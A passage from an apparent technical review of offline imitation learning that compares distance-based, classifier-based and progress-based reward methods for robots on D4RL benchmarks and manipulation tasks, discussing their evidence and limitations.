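These results don't fit a simple contrast between learned and distance-based rewards. The distance-based methods have much higher totals than ORIL, the classifier, but the highest total, by a trivial 0.4 points, belongs to ReLOAD, which measures no distance to the demonstration. ReLOAD learns a sharply peaked reward from expert data. ORIL has the lowest total, but it has the best score on hopper-medium and on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

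The totals are also weak evidence about off-expert behaviour. Lyu and colleagues list the score of the best trajectory in each of the nine datasets, which most of these papers use as the demonstration. Those scores add up to 785.2, so policies that copied the demonstrations perfectly would beat every method in the table, and would beat training on the true rewards by 93 points. A reward that pulls the learner towards the demonstration is therefore close to ideal for this test.

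In Luo and colleagues' results, cloning only the 10% of trajectories with the highest true returns scores 666.2 in total, compared with 466.7 for cloning all of them. A reward that only picks out the better trajectories can therefore account for most of the scores above.

The running tasks do not test the difference between nearest neighbours and transport either. Lyu and colleagues ran OTR and SEABO with the same offline algorithm, and SEABO's total was higher, at 713.3 against 675.8 when the demonstrations included actions and 707.6 against 685.6 when they included only states. Transport has the advantage on the grid because it penalises stalling, but a robot whose demonstration is a steady run has few expert-like states in which to stall.

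SEABO is sensitive to how it finds the neighbours. Replacing the exact search with a graph-based one called HNSW cut the total to 386.4, below the total from cloning all the data. Switching to another exact search made almost no difference. Results also got worse when β was much lower or higher than the usual 0.5 to 1. A user without true rewards would have no easy way to notice either problem.

Mazes are a better test of the distance itself. Across six AntMaze datasets, total scores are 396.2 for OTR, 415.7 for CLUE, 424.7 for ReLOAD and 427.9 for AILOT. The true reward, which is given only at the goal, yields 391.3. Most of AILOT's lead comes from one dataset with a large maze and varied routes, where it scores 66.6 and the others score between 48 and 52. This fits the idea that measuring distance in steps helps where straight lines run through walls, although one dataset is weak evidence.

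Luo and colleagues also found that, among the maze recordings, OTR gave the highest rewards to trajectories close to the demonstrated path, and they describe this as correct. It is correct for imitation, but their picture doesn't show how OTR would reward a different path to the same place.

### Two scores for the same classifier

Papers report two different totals for ORIL, 433.6 and 588.5. Lyu and colleagues give the higher figure, which they took from Luo and colleagues. The lower figure goes back at least to Liu and colleagues, and the AILOT and ReLOAD papers contain the same ORIL scores. The table shows both versions.

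| Dataset | ORIL, Liu and colleagues | ORIL, Luo and colleagues | OTR, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 96.3 | 47.0 | 78.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 20.4 | 61.9 | 79.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 48.7 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 25.1 | 29.7 | 93.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 11.6 | 110.6 | 109.3 |
| All nine | 433.6 | 588.5 | 685.6 |

The two versions of ORIL differ by 155 points, more than the 97-point gap between ORIL and OTR in Luo and colleagues' tests. On walker2d-medium-expert, one version fails almost completely and the other scores slightly higher than OTR.

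The set-ups differed in at least one important way, the source of the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues used the best trajectory of each dataset and paired both rewards with the same offline algorithm, IQL. Liu and colleagues took the demonstrations from a separately trained expert. Half of a medium-expert dataset comes from an expert policy. If the demonstration comes from a different expert, a classifier can learn to tell the two experts apart and score the good half of the data low. That would explain why ORIL collapsed on the medium-expert datasets. Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that adversarial methods label all unlabelled data as poor.

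If this is right, it is evidence for distance-based rewards. CLUE scored 109.3 on walker2d-medium-expert with a demonstration from the separate expert, so it evidently gave useful rewards to good running in a somewhat different style. But Liu and colleagues don't make clear which offline algorithm ORIL used, and the choice of algorithm could explain part of the gap. Their OTR scores also match Luo and colleagues' to the decimal, so OTR's demonstrations in that comparison probably came from the datasets, while CLUE's did not.

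The fairest comparison is therefore the one by Luo and colleagues, which uses the same algorithm and demonstrations for both methods. OTR leads ORIL by 97 points in total across the nine datasets, but 63.5 of those points come from hopper-medium-expert, where each method's standard deviation is more than 20 points. On the other eight datasets, OTR leads by about four points on average, and ORIL is ahead on four of them.

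Luo and colleagues also checked the labels directly on hopper-medium by plotting each trajectory's labelled return against its true return. The correlation was stronger for OTR than for ORIL. This is better evidence about the reward than a policy's score, but it covers only one dataset, whose trajectories all come from a single half-trained policy.

### Data without any expert trajectories

Qu and colleagues ran a more demanding test. The demonstration was a single episode from a fully trained expert, and the unlabelled data were a million steps from a half-trained policy, with no expert trajectories among them. The reward therefore had to rank trajectories that all fell short of the expert. TGE outscored four methods that match the expert's occupancy. It scored 67.9 on Hopper against 65.8 for the best of the four, 48.0 against 43.3 on HalfCheetah, 84.6 against 75.6 on Walker2d and 124.1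 against 100.1 on Ant.

In a second version, half of the million steps came from random actions. TGE lost little on three robots, with scores of 65.3, 44.2 and 79.1, and dropped to 106.3 on Ant. No competing method scored above 16.5 on HalfCheetah, though one reached 78.9 on Walker2d. Cloning scored below 17 on all four robots. TGE evidently gave higher rewards to mediocre running than to random actions, even though neither matched the demonstration. This is the clearest evidence that a distance-based reward can be informative about behaviour unlike the expert's.

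To find out how much the reward itself contributes, Qu and colleagues trained the same offline algorithm, ReBRAC, with five rewards on the half-trained data. One is the same at every step, one uses distances between raw states, and one uses 32-step stretches encoded by a variational auto-encoder (VAE), a simpler network than the diffusion model.

| Robot | Uniform reward | Raw states | VAE | SEABO | TGE |
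|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 60.0 | 61.3 | 60.4 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 42.8 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| Walker2d | 76.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 84.6 |
| Ant | 92.7 | 114.5 | 115.4 | 108.2 | 124.1 |

The uniform reward contains no information about the task, yet its average score is 84% of TGE's. On three of the four robots, it comes within about eight points of TGE. This agrees with the earlier finding that pessimistic learners can do well with wrong rewards on such data. Ant is the only robot on which all the distance-based rewards clearly improve on the uniform reward.

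Part of TGE's lead comes from a second use of the reward. ReBRAC has a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and Qu and colleagues weight this term by the reward, so the policy copies expert-like steps more closely. Without the weighting, TGE scores 63.1 on Hopper, 44.8 on HalfCheetah and 81.0 on Walker2d, two to five points above the uniform reward. On these robots, the labels therefore improve reinforcement learning alone only modestly.

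The reward matters much more when the data are mostly random with 30 expert trajectories mixed in. On HalfCheetah, the uniform reward scores 2.3 and TGE scores 89.7. On Ant, the uniform reward scores 37.8 and the distance-based rewards score between 97 and 111. But the useful trajectories now come from an expert like the one in the demonstration, so the test no longer shows how distance-based rewards value good behaviour that differs from the expert's.

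The distance-based rewards give different results when the 30 expert trajectories are added to half-trained data. On Walker2d, comparing raw states scores 80.4 and SEABO scores 77.8, about the same as the uniform reward's 77.8. The two methods that compare 32-step stretches reach 107.3 and 108.0. A single posture can occur in both good and mediocre running, but a longer stretch shows how the robot is moving. When Qu and colleagues shortened TGE's stretches to one step, its performance also fell substantially. What the method compares seems to matter more here than its use of a distance.

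Other comparisons are less clear because some scores are unstable. For Hopper with random data and 30 expert trajectories, Qu and colleagues report 106.2 for TGE in their main results and 88.9 in their comparison of rewards.

More demonstrations of the same kind did not help. On Hopper and Walker2d, TGE's scores with one, three and ten expert episodes differed by about one point at most. Cutting the demonstrations into 32-step fragments and keeping only a quarter of the fragments lowered its scores by less than three points on all four robots. TGE evidently needs only local examples of the expert's movement, which is enough for running because each stride is much like the last.

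Two further tests used experts with altered bodies, a HalfCheetah with half the usual torso and an Ant with two disabled legs. The unlabelled data came from normal robots, so good behaviour could not look exactly like the demonstration. TGE came close to the expert's performance in both tests, while DILO, an occupancy-matching method, failed to learn a working policy in either. These results support using distance-based rewards for behaviour that differs moderately from the expert's. However, TAILO's classifier also coped with a short-bodied HalfCheetah expert once its training allowed for successes hidden in the unlabelled data, so this ability isn't unique to distance-based rewards.

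TGE also sometimes outperformed its demonstration. On Ant, with half-trained data and 200 expert trajectories, it scored 137.9, compared with the expert's reference score of 130.8. Qu and colleagues explain that the one demonstration may not be the best behaviour in the data, and that rewarding closeness to it can still lead the learner to better behaviour. This works only if the better behaviour is close to the demonstration.

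### Similar but unsuccessful

TGE failed most clearly on a task in which a robot hand has to open a door. The unlabelled data consisted of 30 expert trajectories and a million other steps, about half from human demonstrations and half from a policy cloned from them. TGE scored 11.2, while DILO scored 100.9. The data were evidently good enough to solve the task, so the problem was either TGE's reward or how the learner used it.

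Qu and colleagues suspect that in tasks of this kind, TGE's distance reflects the phase of the task more than success. Running has no such phases, and moving like the expert is nearly the same as doing well.

TGE scored 101.4 on the same door task with a different dataset. The other data in that set were about 6,700 steps of human control, so the 30 expert trajectories made up nearly half of the total, compared with 0.6% in the dataset where TGE failed. The reward had to rank far fewer failures that looked like expert behaviour. But the score fell to 57.9 without the reward-weighted cloning term, so much of TGE's success there came from copying.

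OTR, CLUE and AILOT also fail on this door dataset, all scoring below 0.1 without added expert trajectories. Bobrin and colleagues blame the human recordings, from which it is hard to work out what the person intended. But training on the true reward scores only 1.6 on that dataset, so these failures aren't evidence about distance-based rewards in particular. The result with the 30 added trajectories is stronger evidence because DILO succeeded.

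Qu and colleagues suggest aligning whole trajectories in future work, to separate progress from similarity of phase. OTR already aligns whole trajectories, and on the grid this was enough to lower the score of the early stall. But OTR still scored a robot that stopped next to the goal higher than one that reached it by another route.

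## Can behaviour be credited for where it leads?

A robot may take a route mostly unlike the expert's and still end up where the expert did. One approach therefore credits a recorded action if it leads to a state that the expert visited. Another estimates how much of the task is complete and credits actions that raise the estimate.

### Actions that lead to expert states

Offline reinforcement learning already credits actions for what follows them. ILID, the method that Yue and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on diverse demonstrations, has a similar effect without learning a reward or estimating values. It rests on a modest hypothesis: in a state that the demonstrations don't cover, an action that leads to a known expert state is better than a random one. The method has three steps:

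1. Train a classifier to tell the states in the demonstrations from those in all the data combined. An unlabelled state counts as an expert state if the classifier's output is above 0.2.
2. Find the expert states in each unlabelled trajectory, and select up to 20 actions that came before each of them.
3. Clone the expert's actions in expert states, and the selected actions everywhere else.

For the expert states, ILID also clones unlabelled actions that resemble the expert's, using the same weights as ISW-BC. It excludes the selected actions in those states because they may conflict with the expert's. When Yue and colleagues removed this restriction, training became unstable and ineffective.

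The first classifier takes only states as input, so an action can qualify no matter how much it differs from the expert's. But the classifier still compares densities, so its output is above 0.2 only if a state is less than four times as common in the combined data as in the demonstrations. If a great many other attempts pass through an expert state, ILID may no longer classify it as an expert state.

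In the grid example, ILID selects the shortcut's moves because they lead to the goal, and it keeps those from (1,0) and (2,0), which the expert never visited. It drops the shortcut's first move because the expert also started at (0,0) and went up, and it drops waiting at (0,1) for the same reason. A robot that starts at (0,0) therefore takes the detour, but one at (1,0) goes straight to the goal.

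ILID can thus teach a recovery, but it can't replace the expert's action with a better one. It also gives only partial credit to a long route that joins the expert's route at the goal. If an arm spends 60 steps in states outside the demonstrations before reaching an expert state, ILID selects only the last 20. Reaching an expert state also doesn't always bring the arm closer to success. If the arm knocks an open drawer shut, it may return to a state from the start of the demonstrations, and ILID would then keep the action that shut the drawer.

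### A bound for unfamiliar starting positions

Yue and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem, which assumes that

- episodes last H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step,
- the dynamics are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result,
- the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state,
- the extra data consist of single actions, each leading from a possible starting state to the first state of a demonstration.

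The policy takes these recorded actions in starting states that the demonstrations don't cover. It copies the expert in expert states and acts at random elsewhere. On average, its return falls short of the expert's by at most

H·ε_o + (δ + 1)·√(ε_e·(1 − ε_s)).

Here ε_e is the probability that an episode begins in a state where no demonstration began, ε_s is the same probability for the extra data, and ε_o is the probability that neither covers the starting state. δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states.

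The first term covers starts from which the policy has no known way back, where it could lose the whole return. The second covers starts with a recorded way back, where the policy loses at most 1 on the extra step and at most δ because it joins a demonstration that began elsewhere. It can then repeat the demonstration exactly because the dynamics are deterministic.

Suppose H is 100, δ is 5, ε_e is 0.2, ε_s is 0.1 and ε_o is 0.02. The bound is then 2 + 6 × √0.18, or about 4.5. The bound for cloning the demonstrations alone is H·ε_e, which is 20.

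The theorem covers fewer cases than the method. It applies only to a one-step return to the expert's path at the start of an episode, and it assumes that a robot never strays again after reaching an expert state. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a return that takes 20 steps or a grip that slips halfway through. The theorem also assumes that the expert is optimal, which rules out behaviour better than the expert's.

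### Tests of ILID and of stitching

Yue and colleagues illustrate ILID in Four Rooms, a small grid world where the policies start from a different square than the single expert demonstration. DWBC and ISW-BC, which weight actions by their resemblance to the expert's, learn little about that part of the grid and can't reach the demonstrated path. ILID learns from the recorded actions that lead there.

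In the main tests, the learners had between 1 and 25 demonstrations and 1,000 low-quality trajectories. ILID scored highest on 20 of the 21 tasks, the exception being Hopper. The table gives normalised scores for three of the tasks.

| Task | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
| Lifting an object, from camera images | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

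Zeng and colleagues' offline reward-learning method scored 6.4 in the smallest maze and 0.2 in the other two. Selecting actions seems to matter, because ILID did worse when it used all the low-quality data instead of the selected actions. Performance improved as ILID selected more of the actions before each expert state, then levelled off. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that ILID needs some overlap between the states in the demonstrations and those in the other data.

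ILID searches each recording separately. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching*, extend the search across recordings. They first train a network to predict how states change, and measure the similarity of two states by their distance in the network's internal representation. Their method, SBR, finds unlabelled states close to an expert state and selects the step before each one. The states in these steps then become targets, and the search repeats. If one recording leads to the expert's path and another leads to a state on the way there, SBR can use both. The policy clones the demonstrations and the selected steps, with less weight on steps the search found later.

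SBR had the best score on 7 of 11 D4RL tasks. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, it scored 25.6, while ILID scored 8.3. When SBR measured distances between raw states instead, its score fell to 3.8, so the method depends heavily on its similarity measure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested SBR on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations per task, about 100 failed attempts and other recordings. They report improvements of more than 23% in pouring tea, wiping a whiteboard and picking up a pepper.

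The maze results are less consistent. The demonstrations came from a path planner, and the other data were 1,000 recordings with random goals. One of the methods compared, UDS, uses offline reinforcement learning with flat rewards.

| Maze | DWBC | Flat rewards | ILID | SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 128 | 91 | 135 | 104 |
| medium | 80 | 97 | 114 | 152 |
| large | 161 | 134 | 12 | 84 |

In the large maze, DWBC did best and ILID failed, the opposite of the result with the four-legged robot. ILID may have failed because of the 20-step limit, since much of a large maze may be more than 20 steps from any demonstrated path. SBR's repeated search would reduce this problem, and flat rewards avoid it because value can pass back over any distance. But flat rewards scored below 5 on all four robot-hand tasks, where learning values was evidently much harder. The maze results also show that judging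 behaviour by its resemblance to the expert can work well when the other recordings contain competent movement.

### Paying for progress

A *progress reward* credits behaviour for getting nearer to completing the task. Let P(s) be the estimated share of the task that is complete in state s, from 0 to 1. The reward for a step from s to s′ is then

r = P(s′) − P(s).

This reward has the form of potential-based shaping but replaces the true reward. The agent gets no reward for waiting, and when it recovers from a mistake, it regains the reward it lost.

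The easiest way to get progress labels is from the timing of the demonstrations, so that a step halfway through is labelled 0.5. On the grid, the expert's five squares then have values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the table, P is 0 on every square the expert never visited, which is the worst case for the shortcut. The table also includes a reward equal to the level of progress at each step.

| Trajectory | Total increase in progress | Sum of progress levels | True reward |
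|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Stall at (3,1), next to the goal | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Stall at (0,1) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both successful trajectories now score above both failures, although the estimate contains nothing about the shortcut. Optimal transport scored the stall next to the goal far above the shortcut. The progress reward works here because the shortcut ends on a square the expert also reached. If success left the robot in a state the expert never reached, such as holding the open drawer with a different grip, a reward based on the expert's timing could again be close to 0.

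It also fails to rank the shortcut above the detour. With γ = 0.9, the discounted increases add up to 0.81 for the shortcut and 0.82 for the detour. The detour earns some reward at every step, while the shortcut earns none until the end.

### Learning from failed attempts

Recent models of progress estimate P from video and a written instruction, so they don't need demonstrations of each new task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For expert videos, the training label is the share of the video that has passed. Failed attempts have no labels, so the model also learns to choose the better of two trajectories. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure, some contrast the right task with a different one, and others use an expert video with part of it run backwards to imitate a robot undoing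 its work.

They then compared versions of the model on recordings from places not in the training data. The first column of figures gives the correlation between reward and time within successful videos. The second measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task.

| Training | Tracks time within a success | Ranks different attempts |
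|---|---|---|
| Expert timing only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A model that learned only from expert timing could follow a successful attempt almost perfectly and still do poorly at telling successes from failures, which is necessary for labelling unlabelled data. The same weakness may explain why TGE, which compares stretches of movement, seemed to confuse the phase of a task with success.

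Robometer's offline test used a small robot arm that was absent from Robometer's training data. The first task was to put bread in an oven, and its dataset had 30 successful and 45 failed attempts. The second was to put a red bowl on a blue plate on a cluttered table, and its dataset had 20 successful and 15 failed attempts at each of three tasks, including this one. The researchers used IQL to train policies on the same data with three rewards: Robometer's estimates, scores from an earlier model called RoboReward, and a single reward for success at the end. They chose the best of three discount factors for each reward.

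Over 20 trials per policy, the success rate with Robometer was on average 2.4 times that of the best alternative. This is a strong result because the reward for success distinguished every success from every failure, although it didn't identify the useful parts of a failed attempt. The test provides weaker evidence about new routes, because the successful recordings were all expert demonstrations.

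In this experiment, the reward at each step was the level of progress, so waiting at a high level can give a higher return than finishing, as it did with the classifier reward. At γ = 0.9, staying at a progress of 0.8 indefinitely gives a discounted return of 8, while finishing may bring only one more reward of 1 if the episode then ends. When the robot could practise, Liang and colleagues removed this incentive by adding −1 to the reward at every step before success.

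### Setbacks and recoveries

Elapsed time is a poor label for progress in attempts that include mistakes, because it keeps increasing while the robot drops something and picks it up again. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead have annotators mark each short interval as progressing, regressing or stagnant. A network learns to predict these labels and the probability that the task is complete, and the method adds up the predicted changes to reconstruct a progress curve.

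ARM uses the curve to weight cloning. For a short sequence of H actions starting at step t, it calculates

gain = (P(t + H) − P(t)) × (episode length / average episode length).

The weight rises linearly from 0, for a gain two standard deviations below the average, to 1, for one two standard deviations above it. In a recording of a slip, the slip therefore gets little weight and the recovery gets more. The correction for length stops a slow recording from losing weight just because its progress curve is less steep. But it also stops a recording that finishes in half the time from getting a higher average gain, so ARM gives more weight to efficient parts of a recording but not to faster routes as a whole.

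The test was a two-armed towel-folding task with eight stages. The dataset contained 809 expert demonstrations and 163 episodes in which the robot's errors were corrected. Plain cloning of all the data succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighted cloning with SARM, an earlier progress model that divides a task into stages, raised this to 78.5%. Weighted cloning with ARM's progress estimates succeeded 92.3% of the time using SARM's weighting formula and 99.4% using ARM's own. The improvement is large, and the data include the kind of recovery that a peaked reward tends to undervalue. But the experiment covered only one task and did not separate the effect of the recoveries from the effect of removing hesitant or wasted movement.

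Adding up small changes also has a drawback. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, point out that the curve may fall too slowly after a sudden failure, such as dropping a screw. Their model takes a list of subtasks, selects the unfinished one and estimates how much of it is complete. If k of K subtasks are done and the current one has local progress p, then

P = (k + p)/K.

When a robot is halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks, P is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw it was inserting, P immediately falls to 6/9, or 0.67, but the robot keeps credit for the first six subtasks. For training, annotators mark where subtasks end and where the robot performs badly or loses progress.

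Cao and colleagues tested Grana's rewards offline on two tasks, using recordings that a cloned policy had made, so the data were not limited to expert behaviour. Each reward was the increase in progress over a short sequence of actions, and Grana had no labels for either task. With Grana's rewards, inserting a star-shaped piece succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for the best competing reward. Moving a tube from a box to a rack succeeded in 8 of 12, compared with 5. Grana did better in both tasks, but a difference of three successes could easily be chance.

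Grana's accuracy probably comes partly from the quality of its labels. Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer on two assembly tasks, using either its original labels or Grana's. With the original labels, Robometer scored a well-executed moment above a poor one from the same subtask in 64% of comparisons on one task and 76% on the other. With Grana's labels, those figures rose to 84% and 87%. They also found that progress labels can work without explicit comparisons. On the benchmark where Robometer had scored 0.31 with expert timing alone, their model scored 0.53 with progress labels only, and 0.69 when it had first been trained on 200 annotated tasks.

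These methods require information that ordinary offline imitation doesn't have. In a study with 12 annotators, labelling a minute of video took 1.5 minutes with Grana's labels and 2.6 minutes with direct numerical scores. Robometer avoids new labels for each task but needs a very large collection of videos. A progress reward that beats a distance-based one may therefore owe its advantage as much to this extra information as to how it uses it.

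The list of subtasks can also bring back a preference for the expert's way of working, because Grana measures progress against an order that the user supplies. If a robot tightens a later screw first, Grana doesn't count the step as progress until the earlier subtasks are finished, even if the order makes no difference to the result. The user can supply another valid order, but has to know about it in advance.

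### States that look right

A progress model that uses cameras can score a failure as a success. It cannot detect contact forces or whether a grip is stable, a limitation that Liang and colleagues acknowledge for Robometer. RoboReward often gave its top score when a robot handled the wrong object. While a robot was learning to put a bowl on a table, RoboReward gave 45 false success signals and 6 correct ones, whereas Robometer gave 18 correct ones and no false ones. In offline learning, such errors could raise the value assigned to a common failure.

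One remedy is to withhold the reward when the model's confidence is low. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on ordinary videos to compare short clips. The network matches the robot's last five frames to the most similar clip in a single successful demonstration and uses that clip's position to estimate progress. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if the match is close enough and the estimate is higher than all previous ones.

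Yang and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt to fold cloth. With RARM, the failure earned half as much reward as the success. With four other models, it earned between 82% and 97% as much. Without the confidence check, RARM's reward was about 1.9 times higher for the failure. This is only one pair of attempts, but RARM also had the best overall success rates in tests where robots could practise. After 30 practice attempts at opening a drawer, a robot succeeded in 19 of 30 trials with RARM and in 16 with a reward for success alone.

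The confidence check makes a new route look like an error, because neither matches the demonstration. RARM also gives the same reward for any increase in progress, however large. If each grid square counts as a clip, the detour gets a reward of 5, the stall next to the goal gets 4, and the shortcut gets 1, the same as the stall at (0,1). In the simulated tests, Yang and colleagues also gave the learner a signal for task success, which can correct such a ranking, but an offline learner without rewards has no such signal.

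### Combining closeness and progress

The simplest combination is a weighted sum of the grid's original classifier reward and the increase in progress. The shortcut then scores above the stall next to the goal only if the classifier reward has a weight below about 0.07. With a larger weight, the reward for staying on the expert's squares exceeds the progress reward for the last fifth of the task.

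Another option is to change the balance during training. *UniBYD* (2025) moves from an imitation reward to a goal reward, but its learner has to interact with the environment. An offline learner could make the same switch, but it would still need a goal reward.

ILID suggests copying the expert in familiar states and choosing actions by their results elsewhere. This suits recovery, but it prevents the policy from improving on the expert in states that the expert visited. Weighted cloning instead keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour and uses progress to select which parts to copy.

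Cao and colleagues tested weighted cloning on two assembly tasks, using 20 demonstrations and 12 new recordings. Weighting by progress raised the success rate from 50% to 75% on a model airplane and from 42% to 67% on a model car, with 12 trials each. Because all the new recordings were successful, a reward based on the outcome could not have distinguished useful actions from wasted ones.

But weighted cloning, unlike learned values, does not pass credit back over long distances. In the grid, if each move's weight depends on how much progress it makes, only the shortcut's final move earns credit. The two moves that make it possible get the same weight as standing still.
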